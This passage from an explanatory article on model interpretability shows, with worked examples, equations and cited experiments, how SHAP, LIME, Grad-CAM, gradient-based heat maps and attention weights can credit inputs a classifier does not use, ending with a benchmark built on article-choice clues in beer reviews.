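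In this toy model "the" gets a Shapley value of exactly zero, since no combination of words makes it matter. A function word can gain weight through averaging only if the classifier responds to it in at least some of the altered copies. A neural network could plausibly do this, ignoring "the" in a long review but responding to it in a four-word fragment.

### Words that always appear together

There are two ways to compute the expected score that SHAP uses when features are missing. The conditional version averages the model's output over inputs that share the known values. The interventional version keeps the known values and fills in the rest with values drawn from the data without regard to the known ones. Writing $x_S$ for the known values and $X_{\bar S}$ for the missing ones:

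$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=E\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big]\qquad\qquad v_{\text{int}}(S)=E\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\big]$$

Sarpong and Commey point out that the two versions agree only when the features are independent of each other, which words in a text are not.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) show the consequence in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* with the model $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, which takes no notice of $x_2$. In their data, both features are 0 or both are 1, with equal chances. One can think of a classifier that looks only for "Francisco", in a collection where half of the texts contain "San Francisco" and neither word ever occurs alone. For a text with both words, the expected scores are:

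| Known features | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| none | ½ | ½ |
| $x_1$ ("Francisco") | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ ("San") | 1 | ½ |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The versions differ only in the third row. In the conditional version, knowing that the text contains "San" is enough to infer that it also contains "Francisco", so the expected score rises to 1. The conditional Shapley values are

$$\phi_1=\phi_2=\tfrac12\left(1-\tfrac12\right)+\tfrac12(1-1)=\tfrac14$$

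and the unused word gets half of the credit. In the interventional version, "San" never changes the expected score. Its value is 0, and "Francisco" gets the full ½.

Giving "San" weight is consistent with the dummy axiom, which assigns zero to a feature that changes none of the scores in the table. "San" changes one of the conditional scores, even though the model ignores it. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) therefore states the rule for the model itself, so that a feature should get zero if changing it never changes the model's output, whatever values the other features have. Interventional Shapley values satisfy this rule, but conditional ones do not.

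Sundararajan and Najmi also found the problem in a real dataset. They trained a linear model to predict diabetes progression in 442 patients. Of the ten available features, the model used three, including body mass index and blood pressure, but conditional Shapley values also gave credit to the other seven. This happened partly because exact measurements rarely recur. If no other patient shares any of a patient's values, any single feature identifies that patient, so whichever feature comes first in the order gets all the credit, and all ten end up with equal shares regardless of the model. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that an auditor could see credit on a feature that the model was required to ignore for fairness, and wrongly conclude that the model used it. Their own version, which replaces missing features with the values of one fixed reference input, gave the seven unused features zero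 credit.

A few words are often enough to identify one review in a collection, so conditional values estimated from raw text would have the same problem. The effect should be small for "the", because nearly every text contains it and its presence gives little information about the other words. Rarer unused words like "San" are the most likely to gain credit this way.

Janzing and colleagues think the interventional version is right because a model's inputs cause its output, however the features are related in the world. To measure the effect of one input, one has to set it to a value and let the others vary as they usually do. Lundberg and Lee had proposed the conditional version and used the interventional one as an easier approximation. By this argument, the approximation was the correct method, and estimating the conditional version more accurately makes SHAP worse. *A Framework for Evaluating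 Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2021) describes one extension of this kind, SHAPR, which takes account of dependence between features. Whether "San" gets credit can therefore depend on which software is used.

The main objection to the interventional version is that it runs the model on inputs that don't occur, such as texts with "San" but no "Francisco". *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) tries to combine the two versions by splitting each Shapley value into parts. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) advises against using Shapley values for this purpose except in narrow settings where their meaning is clear.

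Chen and colleagues think the choice should depend on the purpose, and they reject zero credit for unused features as a general rule. If several genes rise and fall together, a model may pick one of them more or less arbitrarily, but a biologist looking for candidates to test would want to see them all. Credit on an unused feature might also reveal that a model relies on a forbidden feature indirectly, through others that correlate with it, though they admit that an ordinary correlation analysis could do that too. But for most explanations, which aim to explain the model itself, they also prefer the interventional version. Highlights are explanations of this kind, because a highlight is meant to show what the classifier used.

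The interventional version can still give weight to "good" in the toy review. It guarantees zero only for features that the model doesn't use on any input, and the toy model uses "good" on some inputs.

### Chance and the fixed-length list

Because LIME's altered copies are a random sample, chance can give weight to a word that the classifier never uses. Take the toy review again, and suppose that LIME made only four copies. With respect to "the", "good" and "nice", they look like this:

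| Words kept | Score |
|---|---|
| "the", "good" | 0.6 |
| "the", "nice" | 0.7 |
| "good", "nice" | 0.7 |
| none of the three | 0 |

LIME now looks for fixed weights that add up to these scores. Weights of 0.3 for "the", 0.3 for "good" and 0.4 for "nice" reproduce all four exactly. If "the" had a weight of zero, "good" would need 0.6 and "nice" 0.7 to match the first two copies, but the third copy would then score 1.3 instead of 0.7. In the toy model, "good" adds nothing once "nice" is present, which a sum of fixed weights can't express. The only copy in this sample with both words happens to lack "the", so LIME can fit the scores by giving "the" the same weight as "good".

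There are eight ways to keep or delete three words. If LIME had drawn the other four copies, "the" would have received a weight of −0.3. The two errors cancel, giving a weight of zero, when LIME uses all eight copies and counts them equally.

The error therefore needs two ingredients, a limited sample and a classifier that does something other than add up word weights. For a classifier that only adds, the fit would be exact and unused words would get zero from any sufficiently varied sample. In other cases, standard regression theory gives a rough size for the error. If LIME keeps each word in half of the copies and counts all copies equally, the weight of an unused word typically misses zero by about

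$$\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of copies and $\sigma$ is the typical gap between the classifier's output and the best additive fit. In the toy review that gap is 0.15, so the error is about 0.03 with 100 copies, just under 0.01 with 1,000 and 0.003 with 10,000. Halving it takes four times as many copies.

LIME's proximity weights make some copies count for less, which leaves less information in the sample. They can also give an unused word a small weight, however many copies LIME makes. Suppose copies of the toy review count 1 if they keep all three words, 0.5 if they keep two, 0.2 if they keep one and 0.1 if they keep none. Then "the" gets a weight of about 0.01 even when the sample contains all eight combinations.

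Whether SHAP can give weight to a word the classifier ignores depends on how the software estimates the values. One common approach fits a weighted regression to a sample of subsets of the words, much as LIME does, and can make the same kind of error. Another adds the words one by one in random orders. Each comparison is then between two inputs that differ only in the tested word, so a word the classifier never uses always gets exactly zero, provided the software fills in the missing words identically in both inputs.

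Experiments fit this account, though they do not isolate sampling error. Carmichael and Scheirer tested LIME, SHAP and three other methods on models built so that each feature's true contribution was known. All five methods began to fail as the number of features grew and as more features acted in combination, which also widens the gap $\sigma$. In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) trained networks on artificial data with 20 features, of which 14 or 15 had nothing to do with the label, and ran LIME with 1,000 altered copies of each input. LIME gave these unrelated features 17% of the credit when the label followed from a weighted sum, and over 60% in two tasks with curves and interactions. Some of that credit may be deserved, because the networks in the harder tasks had fitted their training data perfectly, including random errors in the labels, and could have used the unrelated features to do it.

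When an explanation highlights a fixed number of words and the classifier uses fewer, unused words fill the remaining places because these small errors give them some weight. More copies would shrink those weights towards zero but couldn't remove the words from the list, because its length is fixed.

With fewer copies, unused words can also push used ones off the list. If a classifier uses five words of a 145-word beer review, the weights of the other 140 are random errors, and the largest is typically nearly three times their standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.01, a used word whose true weight is below about 0.03 may lose its place to "the" or "of". The unused words on the list are there by chance, so a second run with different random copies would tend to replace them but keep the strongly weighted words. A reader who sees only one list, all in one colour, cannot tell which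 words are there by chance.

### The logic-based critique

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva, who study explanations with formal logic, checked how accurately the SHAP software approximates exact Shapley values. They report that on 3,200 inputs to small decision trees, SHAP ranked the features in the same order as the exact values only 113 times. They then concluded that the exact values were also misleading.

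A feature's relevance can be judged by sufficiency. A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. The set is minimal if no smaller set inside it is also sufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. This definition handles duplicates sensibly. In the spam message with both "prize" and "winner", each word is sufficient by itself, so both are relevant.

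One of their counterexamples has three yes-or-no features:

$$f=\begin{cases}x_2&\text{if } x_1=1\\x_3&\text{if } x_1=0\end{cases}$$

A filter could flag messages containing "meeting" only if they also contain "password", and flag all other messages only if they contain "prize". It would pass a message with "meeting" and "prize" but no "password". The presence of "meeting" and the absence of "password" guarantee that result, and no other minimal set of the message's features does, so "prize" is irrelevant.

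Its Shapley value is nevertheless 1/8, if all eight combinations of features are equally likely. When nothing else is known, learning that the message contains "prize" raises the expected output from ½ to ¾, a step with a weight of 1/3 in Shapley's formula. When only the absence of "password" is known, it raises the expected output from ¼ to ½, with a weight of 1/6. It makes no difference once "meeting" is known:

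$$\phi_3=\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac14+\tfrac16\cdot\tfrac14=\tfrac18$$

The other values are −1/4 for "meeting" and −3/8 for the missing "password", so "prize" at least comes last.

In a later example the order is wrong too. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, use a model that returns 1 whenever feature 1 is on. If feature 1 is off, the model returns 3/2 when feature 2 is on and −1/2 when it is off. With both features on, the output is 1, and feature 1 alone guarantees it. The expected scores are ¾ with nothing known, 1 with feature 1, 5/4 with feature 2 and 1 with both:

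$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\left(1-\tfrac34\right)+\tfrac12\left(1-\tfrac54\right)=0\qquad\qquad\phi_2=\tfrac12\left(\tfrac54-\tfrac34\right)+\tfrac12(1-1)=\tfrac14$$

A highlight based on these values would mark only the feature that could not have changed the result.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that for any number of features from four upwards, there is a function and an input for which an irrelevant feature has the largest score. These proofs show that such cases exist, but not how often a trained text classifier produces them. The worked examples also assume that every combination of features is equally likely, which is far from true of words.

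One defence of SHAP is that researchers have used it in many published discoveries and cited the original paper more than 34,000 times. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) quote this defence in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* and answer that popularity cannot establish rigour, and that scientists should reassess the most significant conclusions drawn with SHAP. They respond to the objection that their examples used only a handful of discrete values by presenting a model whose inputs and outputs vary continuously and whose scores mislead in the same way.

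The neighbourhood defence is a better reply. All of the credit for "prize" comes from steps at which "meeting" is still unknown. The average at those steps includes messages without "meeting", and in those messages the filter does check for "prize". The deletion test in the previous section would also count "prize", since deleting "meeting" would get the message flagged and then deleting "prize" would clear it again. So the critique objects to averaging over altered inputs, as one might with "good" in the toy review, and gives an exact definition of what should count instead. It does not show an error in Shapley's arithmetic. The two-feature example is harder to defend, because the averaging there cancels out the credit of the feature that determined the result.

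In 2023, Huang and Marques-Silva doubted that anyone could repair the definition and still compute it efficiently. A year later, Létoffé and colleagues proposed a repair that keeps Shapley's formula and changes the scores that go into it:

$$v(S)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if } S \text{ is sufficient for the prediction}\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Under the new score in *The Explanation Game* (2025), a feature gets credit when fixing it turns an insufficient set of features into a sufficient one. Létoffé and colleagues prove that this score is zero exactly when a feature is irrelevant. In the two-feature example, feature 1 gets 1 and feature 2 gets 0. In the spam filter, "meeting" and the missing "password" get ½ each and "prize" gets 0. If words can only be deleted, "nice" in the toy review gets 1 and "good" gets 0.

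The doubts about efficiency were justified. For a class of logical circuits, a computer can calculate ordinary SHAP scores quickly, but calculating the new scores is NP-hard, which means that no fast general method is known and most computer scientists expect none. Létoffé and colleagues also tried a change that needs less computation, which runs the existing SHAP software on the yes-or-no question of whether the prediction stays the same. On six small trees from earlier counterexamples, ordinary SHAP scored an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of 112 inputs. The modified version never did, although in theory it still can.

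The corrected scores often rank features very differently from SHAP. Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features from SHAP with those from nuSHAP, a program that estimates the corrected scores. Their measure of similarity is 1 when the rankings match and 0 when they have nothing in common. It averaged 0.84 for a dataset of iris flowers, which has only four features, but 0.05 for one of the larger tables and 0 for images of handwritten digits. This disagreement is evidence against SHAP only if one already accepts sufficiency as the standard.

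That standard is harder to apply when the output is a number, because somebody has to decide how large a change counts as a different prediction. If the toy model's scores of 0.6 and 0.7 count as the same, "good" becomes sufficient by itself, and "good" and "nice" get ½ each. For a neural network that reads long texts, a set of words that guarantees the label no matter what replaces the others would probably include most of the text, so few words would be irrelevant.

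For complex models, nuSHAP skips the full check and calls a set of words sufficient if no input in a sample contradicts it, so a word the classifier ignores can still get credit by chance. Suppose a classifier ignores "the", and the sample consists of "the beer was good", which it labels positive, and "beer was bad", which it labels negative. The only sampled text with "the" is positive, so "the" appears to guarantee a positive label and gets as much credit as "good".

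## Why do heat maps and attention weights mark inputs the model does not use?

LIME and SHAP can credit an unused word because they rely only on the classifier's outputs. Methods that use the numbers inside the network can also mark inputs that had no effect, but for different reasons. The clearest case is Grad-CAM, a popular method for image classifiers.

### One coefficient for a whole map

Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks. These slide small filters over an image, and each filter produces an activation map, a grid of numbers that show how strongly the filter responded at each place. Later layers turn the last set of maps into a score $s$ for each class. Grad-CAM takes the derivative of one class's score with respect to every cell in these maps, averages the derivatives over each map to get a coefficient $\alpha$, and uses the coefficients to add the maps together:

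$$\alpha_f=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\partial s}{\partial A^f_i}\qquad\qquad \text{heat}_i=\max\Big(0,\;\sum_f \alpha_f A^f_i\Big)$$

Here $A^f_i$ is the activation of filter $f$ in cell $i$, and $n$ is the number of cells in a map. The result is a coarse grid, which the software enlarges to the size of the image.

Grad-CAM multiplies a whole activation map by one coefficient, even if the later layers treat the map's cells differently. Suppose a map has two cells, with an activation of 2 in the top cell and 3 in the bottom one, and the score is 4 times the top activation plus 0 times the bottom one. The derivatives are 4 and 0, so the coefficient is their average, 2, and Grad-CAM gives the top cell 4 and the bottom cell 6. The bottom cell is brighter, although changing its activation would not change the score.

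Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this flaw and proposed a method that skips the averaging. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own derivative:

$$\text{heat}_i=\sum_f \frac{\partial s}{\partial A^f_i}\,A^f_i$$

In the example, the top cell gets 8 and the bottom cell gets 0. If only one fully connected layer (one with a separate weight for every cell) follows the maps, the network computes the score by adding up these products and a constant, so a cell with no influence always gets 0.

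Many modern networks, including ResNets, average each of the last maps to a single number before the final layer. All the cells in a map then have the same weight, so averaging the derivatives changes nothing, and the two methods give identical heat maps. Draelos and Carin offer no guarantee for either method on networks with several fully connected layers.

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested the flaw on a network that gets no information from the bottom of its images. They modified VGG16, an image classifier, to end in maps of 14 by 14 cells followed by three fully connected layers. They then set all the weights from the bottom nine rows of the maps to zero and kept them at zero during training. Each cell in the remaining five rows depends on a fairly large patch of the image, so the network could still use the top 170 of the 224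 rows of pixels. The other 54 rows, 24% of the image, could not affect the output.

This network put the correct class among its top five guesses for 87.0% of test images, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the cut. Taimeskhanov and colleagues think the drop in accuracy was small because the photos usually show their subject near the centre.

They tested the heat maps on two sets of 100 images, each with one animal in the upper part and another of the same kind in the unused band. They made one set by joining parts of two photos and the other by having an image generator draw one animal on top of another. They then divided the size of the heat map inside the band by its size over the whole image, where size is the square root of the sum of the squared values. The table gives the average ratio, multiplied by 100.

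| Method | Joined photos | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ScoreCAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| AblationCAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGradCAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| GradCAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| EigenCAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

Each score is the square root of the band's share of the heat map's squared brightness, multiplied by 100. The band covers 24% of the image, so an evenly bright map would score 49. Grad-CAM's 22.7 corresponds to about 5% of the squared brightness, so it usually marked the band much less strongly than the rest of the image, though the ratio varied a lot between images. EigenCAM, which derives its heat map from the activations alone, did no better than an even map.

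A filter that responds to fur responds to both animals. If fur in the upper part raises the score, the filter's map gets a positive coefficient. That coefficient applies to the whole map, so it also highlights the fur in the band. ScoreCAM, AblationCAM and most of the others calculate the coefficient differently, but they still apply a single coefficient to each map.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved a theorem about a simple, untrained network with random weights, whose lower half is cut off in the same way. If the network has more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected value is above zero wherever the image is not blank, and the lower bound on that value grows with the number of filters and the brightness of the patch. But the expected value is an average over random networks. In an unused cell, the sum Grad-CAM computes is as likely to be negative as positive, and Grad-CAM replaces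 negative sums with zero. About half of these networks would therefore leave any given unused cell dark, and the average is positive because the negative sums no longer offset the positive ones. The evidence that trained networks have the problem comes from the experiment.

HiResCAM scores zero here, even though this network has three fully connected layers, because all the derivatives in the bottom nine rows are zero. However, those nine rows cover 61% of the enlarged heat map, so HiResCAM leaves far more of the image dark than the 24% that was out of the network's reach. Its guarantee applies to cells of the last maps, and a cell can respond to pixels some distance from where it appears in the heat map.

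People may still prefer Grad-CAM's less faithful heat maps. Draelos and Carin showed online workers 250 pairs of heat maps, and for most kinds of object the workers were more likely to call Grad-CAM's highlight bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. Grad-CAM can also make a model look worse than it is. For two lung findings in chest scans, HiResCAM marked the lungs but Grad-CAM marked the heart and the body wall, so a doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM image could wrongly suspect that the model relied on a shortcut.

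### Heat maps that follow brightness

Several other methods multiply a derivative by the input's value, so the scores they assign depend partly on how large that value is. Suppose a network adds 0.1 times a pixel's brightness to its output, and the brightness is 0.9. The product is 0.09. If the same picture is stored with 1 for black and 0 for white, the pixel's value becomes 0.1, and a network that gives the same outputs needs a derivative of −0.1. The product is then −0.01, one ninth of the size, although neither the picture nor the output has changed.

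In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice. They trained networks to tell 4,800 pictures of cats from 4,800 pictures of dogs under three conditions. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so the watermark was informative. In the second, half of each had one, and in the third there were no watermarks. The study was partly a response to a famous success of a method called layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which highlighted a photographer's watermark that turned out to be more common in pictures of horses than of cars.

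They then explained the networks' outputs for test pictures with and without the watermark, using five methods: Integrated Gradients, a gradient version of SHAP, two versions of LRP (which passes the score back through the network layer by layer), and deconvolution (which roughly runs the network in reverse). For each method, they divided the average importance in the watermark's area by the average over the whole picture. This ratio was around 1 without a watermark and around 2 with one, whichever way the network had learned.

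For the five methods, the presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio. Whether the watermark had been informative in training explained only 2% to 3%. The result was similar for an edge detector with no access to any network, where the watermark's presence explained 39% of the variation.

These results are about whether the watermark was informative, which is not the same as whether it influenced the output. Clark and colleagues measured accuracy with AUROC, the chance that a network gives a random dog a higher score for "dog" than a random cat:

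| Watermarks in training | Test: informative | Test: uninformative | Test: none |
|---|---|---|---|
| informative | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| uninformative | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| none | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The networks in the last row had never received a watermark in training, but their performance fell from 0.898 to 0.871 when half of the test pictures had one. It fell further, to 0.847, when most of the dogs had one and most of the cats did not, as would be expected if the watermark tended to lower the score for "dog". So these networks did not fully ignore the watermark, and a highlight on it was at least partly correct. They also gave it more importance than the other networks did, which is consistent with its effect on their performance.

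The first two rows are stronger evidence against the methods. Networks trained with informative watermarks relied on them heavily, since their AUROC dropped by 0.133 when the watermarks stopped being informative. For networks trained with uninformative watermarks, the presence of a watermark made almost no difference. The watermark's influence evidently differed a great deal between the two groups, but the highlights were nearly the same. However, AUROC doesn't show whether the watermark changed the output for a particular picture, and a network might also use an uninformative watermark as a suppressor.

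Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the colours stored the other way round, so that the bright watermark had small values. The pictures were the same and the networks were about as accurate. SHAP and one version of LRP gave the watermarked area *less* importance than the same area without a watermark. Integrated Gradients did too, except in networks trained without watermarks, where there was no visible difference. Deconvolution and the other version of LRP still gave it more, apparently because they respond to edges, which remain when the colours are inverted. Draelos and Carin mention earlier work which found that deconvolution partly reconstructs the input image.

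In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues changed the lightness of whole pictures, using 15,000 of animals and 15,000 of vehicles. In one condition, they darkened half of the animals and lightened half of the vehicles, so that a dark picture was as strong a clue as a light one. The networks' AUROC fell from 0.968 to 0.643 when lightness stopped being informative, which shows that they had learned the clue. Yet all the methods except deconvolution gave lightness more importance in lightened pictures and less in darkened ones. They did the same for networks trained on pictures without these changes.

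Multiplying a pixel's derivative by its value can make a small effect look large, so a highlight that shows only the top-scoring pixels may favour a bright, nearly irrelevant pixel over a dark one that mattered. A pixel that never affects the output still scores zero, because its derivative is zero. The method from the first section that multiplies derivatives by the numbers in a word's embedding could likewise favour words with large numbers.

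### A large weight on a small vector

Attention weights can also mislead because they leave out the length of the vectors they multiply. Suppose a comma has a weight of 0.8 and a vector of length 0.1, while "awful" has a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 2. The comma adds a vector of length 0.08 to the attention layer's sum, and "awful" adds one of length 0.4. A heat map of the weights would show the comma four times as strongly as "awful", even though the comma contributes one fifth as much.

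Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, looked for this pattern in BERT using 992 Wikipedia passages. BERT puts a special token at the start of its input and separator tokens after each paragraph. These tokens, along with commas and periods, had very large weights but generally made small contributions. For the separators, weight and vector length largely cancelled out, with a rank correlation of −0.69, where −1 would mean that the two put the tokens in exactly opposite orders.

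Common words like "the" tend to have short vectors in BERT. Kobayashi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between how rare a word is and how long its vector is, but only 0.06 between rarity and attention weight. The short vectors reduce the influence of common words, and a heat map of attention weights doesn't show this. Vector length is also an incomplete measure of influence, because long vectors can point in opposite directions and cancel, and later layers may respond strongly to a small change.

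A large attention weight can also mark a position the classifier uses even when it doesn't use the word there, because the vector at that position usually includes information from neighbouring words. If the vector at "the" in "the awful beer" mostly contains information about "awful", the classifier may need that vector but not the word "the".

Jain and Wallace found evidence that this mixing matters by comparing attention weights with gradient scores in two kinds of classifier. One processes the text in both directions before the attention layer, so each vector depends on the whole text. The other computes each vector from a single word. The two rankings of words agreed much better in the second kind. On film reviews, their Kendall correlation, which is 0 for unrelated rankings and 1 for identical ones, was about 0.65 instead of 0.37. On newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey, it was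 about 0.65 instead of 0.1. In the second kind of classifier, a word can affect the output only through its own position, so the attention weight there better reflects the word's influence.

### Somewhere to put the attention

An attention head's weights must add up to one, even when there is nothing useful to attend to. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) explains that in most language models, the head then puts its weight on the first token. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. The first token is usually a marker for the beginning of the text, with no meaning of its own.

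The first token gets 52% of all attention in GPT2-Medium, according to *From Attention to Activation* (2024). In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues found that it gets almost 80% for a typical prompt in the largest Llama 3.1 model.

Barbero and colleagues also examined one head in the first layer of another model, Gemma 7B. The head attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the beginning marker. The marker had the shortest vector and the apostrophe the longest, so attending to the marker does almost nothing. They think this is useful because layers that keep mixing information between tokens eventually make the tokens hard to tell apart. When they removed the marker and changed one word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the network than it did with the marker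 in place.

Whether a model uses its sink depends on whether "use" means needing a token in that place or needing that token's content. In small models trained with the marker always in first place, removing it raised the prediction error from 2.69 to 7.56, so a deletion test would rate the marker as very important. But the models seem to need a token in that place more than they need its content. When Barbero and colleagues trained a model without a fixed marker, the sink formed on the first token anyway, whatever it was. If a review begins with "The", a model like this would give "The" a great deal of attention, and would presumably do the same for "A" or "My". A reader of the heat map would think the word itself had mattered.

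The first token suits this role partly because every later token can attend to it and it takes in nothing from them (*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, 2025). Sinks also occur elsewhere. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) found them in a translation model, on punctuation and on the tags that name the language. In models that process images and text, *BOS Summary* (2026) describes them on image patches with little information.

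The translation study recommends filtering out sinks before interpreting the weights. This makes the heat map easier to read but can exaggerate the remaining weights. If the marker has 80% of the attention and "of" has 2%, rescaling the remaining weights to add up to one gives "of" 10%. Filtering may also hide information the model uses, since *BOS Summary* cites recent work arguing that sinks contain information about the whole text that shapes the output.

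Attention to ordinary words can be uninformative too. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined a language model that was told not to say a certain word and sometimes said it anyway. At the moment of decision, the forbidden word in the instructions received an average attention weight of 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it complied. "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. A heat map of these weights would have looked almost the same whether or not the model obeyed.

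### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace argued against treating attention as an explanation mainly by replacing a classifier's attention weights and checking whether its output changed. One classifier gave a film review a score of 0.01, which is very negative, with its attention on "waste" in "what a waste of time". They found other weights for the same review that put the attention on "was" and still gave 0.01. Randomly shuffling the original weights typically changed the score by only 0.006. They argue that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the score, so highlighting either as the reason is misleading.

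Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept that attention weights correlate weakly with other measures of importance, but reject the argument that attention fails as an explanation because different weights can produce the same output. They write that the classifier learned to compute its weights together with everything else, so weights inserted from outside reveal little about how it works. The reviews average 179 tokens and the output is a single number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights lead to the same result. In their view, attention provides *an* explanation, and the existence of others doesn't refute it.

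They also checked whether the classifiers needed attention at all by training versions that weighted every position equally. On news articles, the F1 score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so they stopped using that dataset to test the question. On hospital notes about diabetes, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. The equal-weight versions are separate networks, so a small drop doesn't prove that the original classifier made no use of its attention weights, but it does suggest that the contrasts in its heat maps contributed little to its predictions.

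Their most interesting test gives the weights to a simpler model that processes each word separately. They compared four sources of weights, including an "adversary", a whole network they trained to make similar predictions from very different attention weights. The table shows the simpler model's F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes notes | Anaemia notes | Single sentences | Film reviews |
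|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original attention network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights did best on three datasets and nearly tied with the adversary's on anaemia, so they must contain some information about which words are useful, even to a model that can't see the context. This is good evidence that attention weights are not arbitrary, but weak evidence about any single highlight, because a classifier could put most of its attention on useful words and some on a "the" that contributed nothing without changing these averages much.

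People still use attention as an explanation. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) does so for a model that predicts which laws apply to a court case. It checks the explanations by removing the sentences with the most attention and seeing how the predictions change. This check can show that the marked sentences mattered as a group, but one of them may have had no effect on the prediction.

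A more ambitious approach is to learn which attention heads to rely on. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, start from the observation that heads serve different functions. They gave a language model a report on a football game and asked for the length of a kicker's shortest field goal. One head attended to "27", "21" and "25", the lengths of the kicker's three field goals, while others attended to seemingly unrelated parts of the report. Averaging the weights over all heads, a common practice, gave the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

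Their method, AT2, gives each head $h$ a coefficient $\theta_h$ and scores a token $t$ by

$$\text{score}(t)=\sum_h \theta_h\, a_h(t)$$

where $a_h(t)$ is the attention that the head pays to the token, averaged over the answer. To find the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 examples, blocked random halves of the tokens 32 times in each, and recorded how the probability of the model's answer changed. They then chose the coefficients whose scores best predicted those changes. This costs about as much as running the model 64,000 times, but only once per model. Afterwards, explaining a new answer takes less than half as long as running the model once.

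AT2 predicted the effects of blocking tokens about as well as methods that repeat the blocking experiment for every answer. It also worked for Phi-3.5-mini, on which plain averaging did poorly. So attention weights contain usable information about influence, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues needed deletion experiments to extract it. AT2 can still assign influence to a token that had none, because a head's coefficient applies to every token the head attends to. If a useful head puts some of its weight on an irrelevant "the", that weight counts as much as the same weight on "21", unless other heads offset it.

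## What happened when only some uses of "a" and "the" predicted the label?

We can call a highlight on "the" false only if we know that the classifier did not need that "the", and we can't tell this from ordinary reviews. Zhou and colleagues therefore built reviews in which some uses of "a" and "the" predict the label, while other uses of the same words are unrelated to it.

### Building the reviews

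They took 12,000 beer reviews and replaced the real labels with random ones. After this step, nothing the reviewers wrote helps to predict the label, and a classifier that reads the original text can expect to be right half of the time. In the general form of the method, each label survives with probability $r$ and flips otherwise, so without some added clue no classifier can expect an accuracy above

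$$p^*=\max(r,\,1-r)$$

The text experiments use $r=0.5$.

Adding a clue without changing the labels would not be enough to establish which features the classifier uses. An earlier benchmark paired pictures of dogs and birds with backgrounds that matched the label perfectly, on the assumption that an accurate classifier must be using the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier on those pictures and found that it was accurate on the background alone, on the animal alone and on both together, so there was no way to tell whether a correct highlight should mark the background or the animal.

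The clue in the beer reviews is the choice of article. One review begins "I bought the beer at a local grocery store during a sales event". It has 40 tokens, with three articles in the first half and two in the second. Suppose that its random label is positive and that "the" is the clue for positive:

| Step | Articles in the first half | Articles in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| Original review | *the* beer, *a* local grocery store, *a* sales event | *a* particularly good one, *the* best |
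| The label sets the first half to "the" | *the* beer, *the* local grocery store, *the* sales event | *a* particularly good one, *the* best |
| A separate random draw sets the second half to "a" | *the* beer, *the* local grocery store, *the* sales event | *a* particularly good one, *a* best |

If the label had been negative, the first half would have received "a". The article for the second half is drawn regardless of the label, so "the" appears there in about half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones. The articles in the first half are therefore correlating and those in the second half non-correlating, and Zhou and colleagues call this dataset CN. In a second dataset, NC, the order is reversed. The review with six highlighted articles comes from NC.

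All the classifiers reached an accuracy above 97% on 1,000 test reviews. A classifier that took no notice of the correlating articles would be guessing, and the chance of guessing at least 970 labels correctly is

$$\sum_{n=970}^{1000}\binom{1000}{n}\,0.5^{1000}\approx 2\times10^{-244}$$

The classifiers must also have distinguished between the two halves of each review. A classifier that used only which articles a review contains, and not where they are, could determine the label only when both halves have the same article. That happens in half of the reviews, so guessing on the rest would result in 75% accuracy overall.

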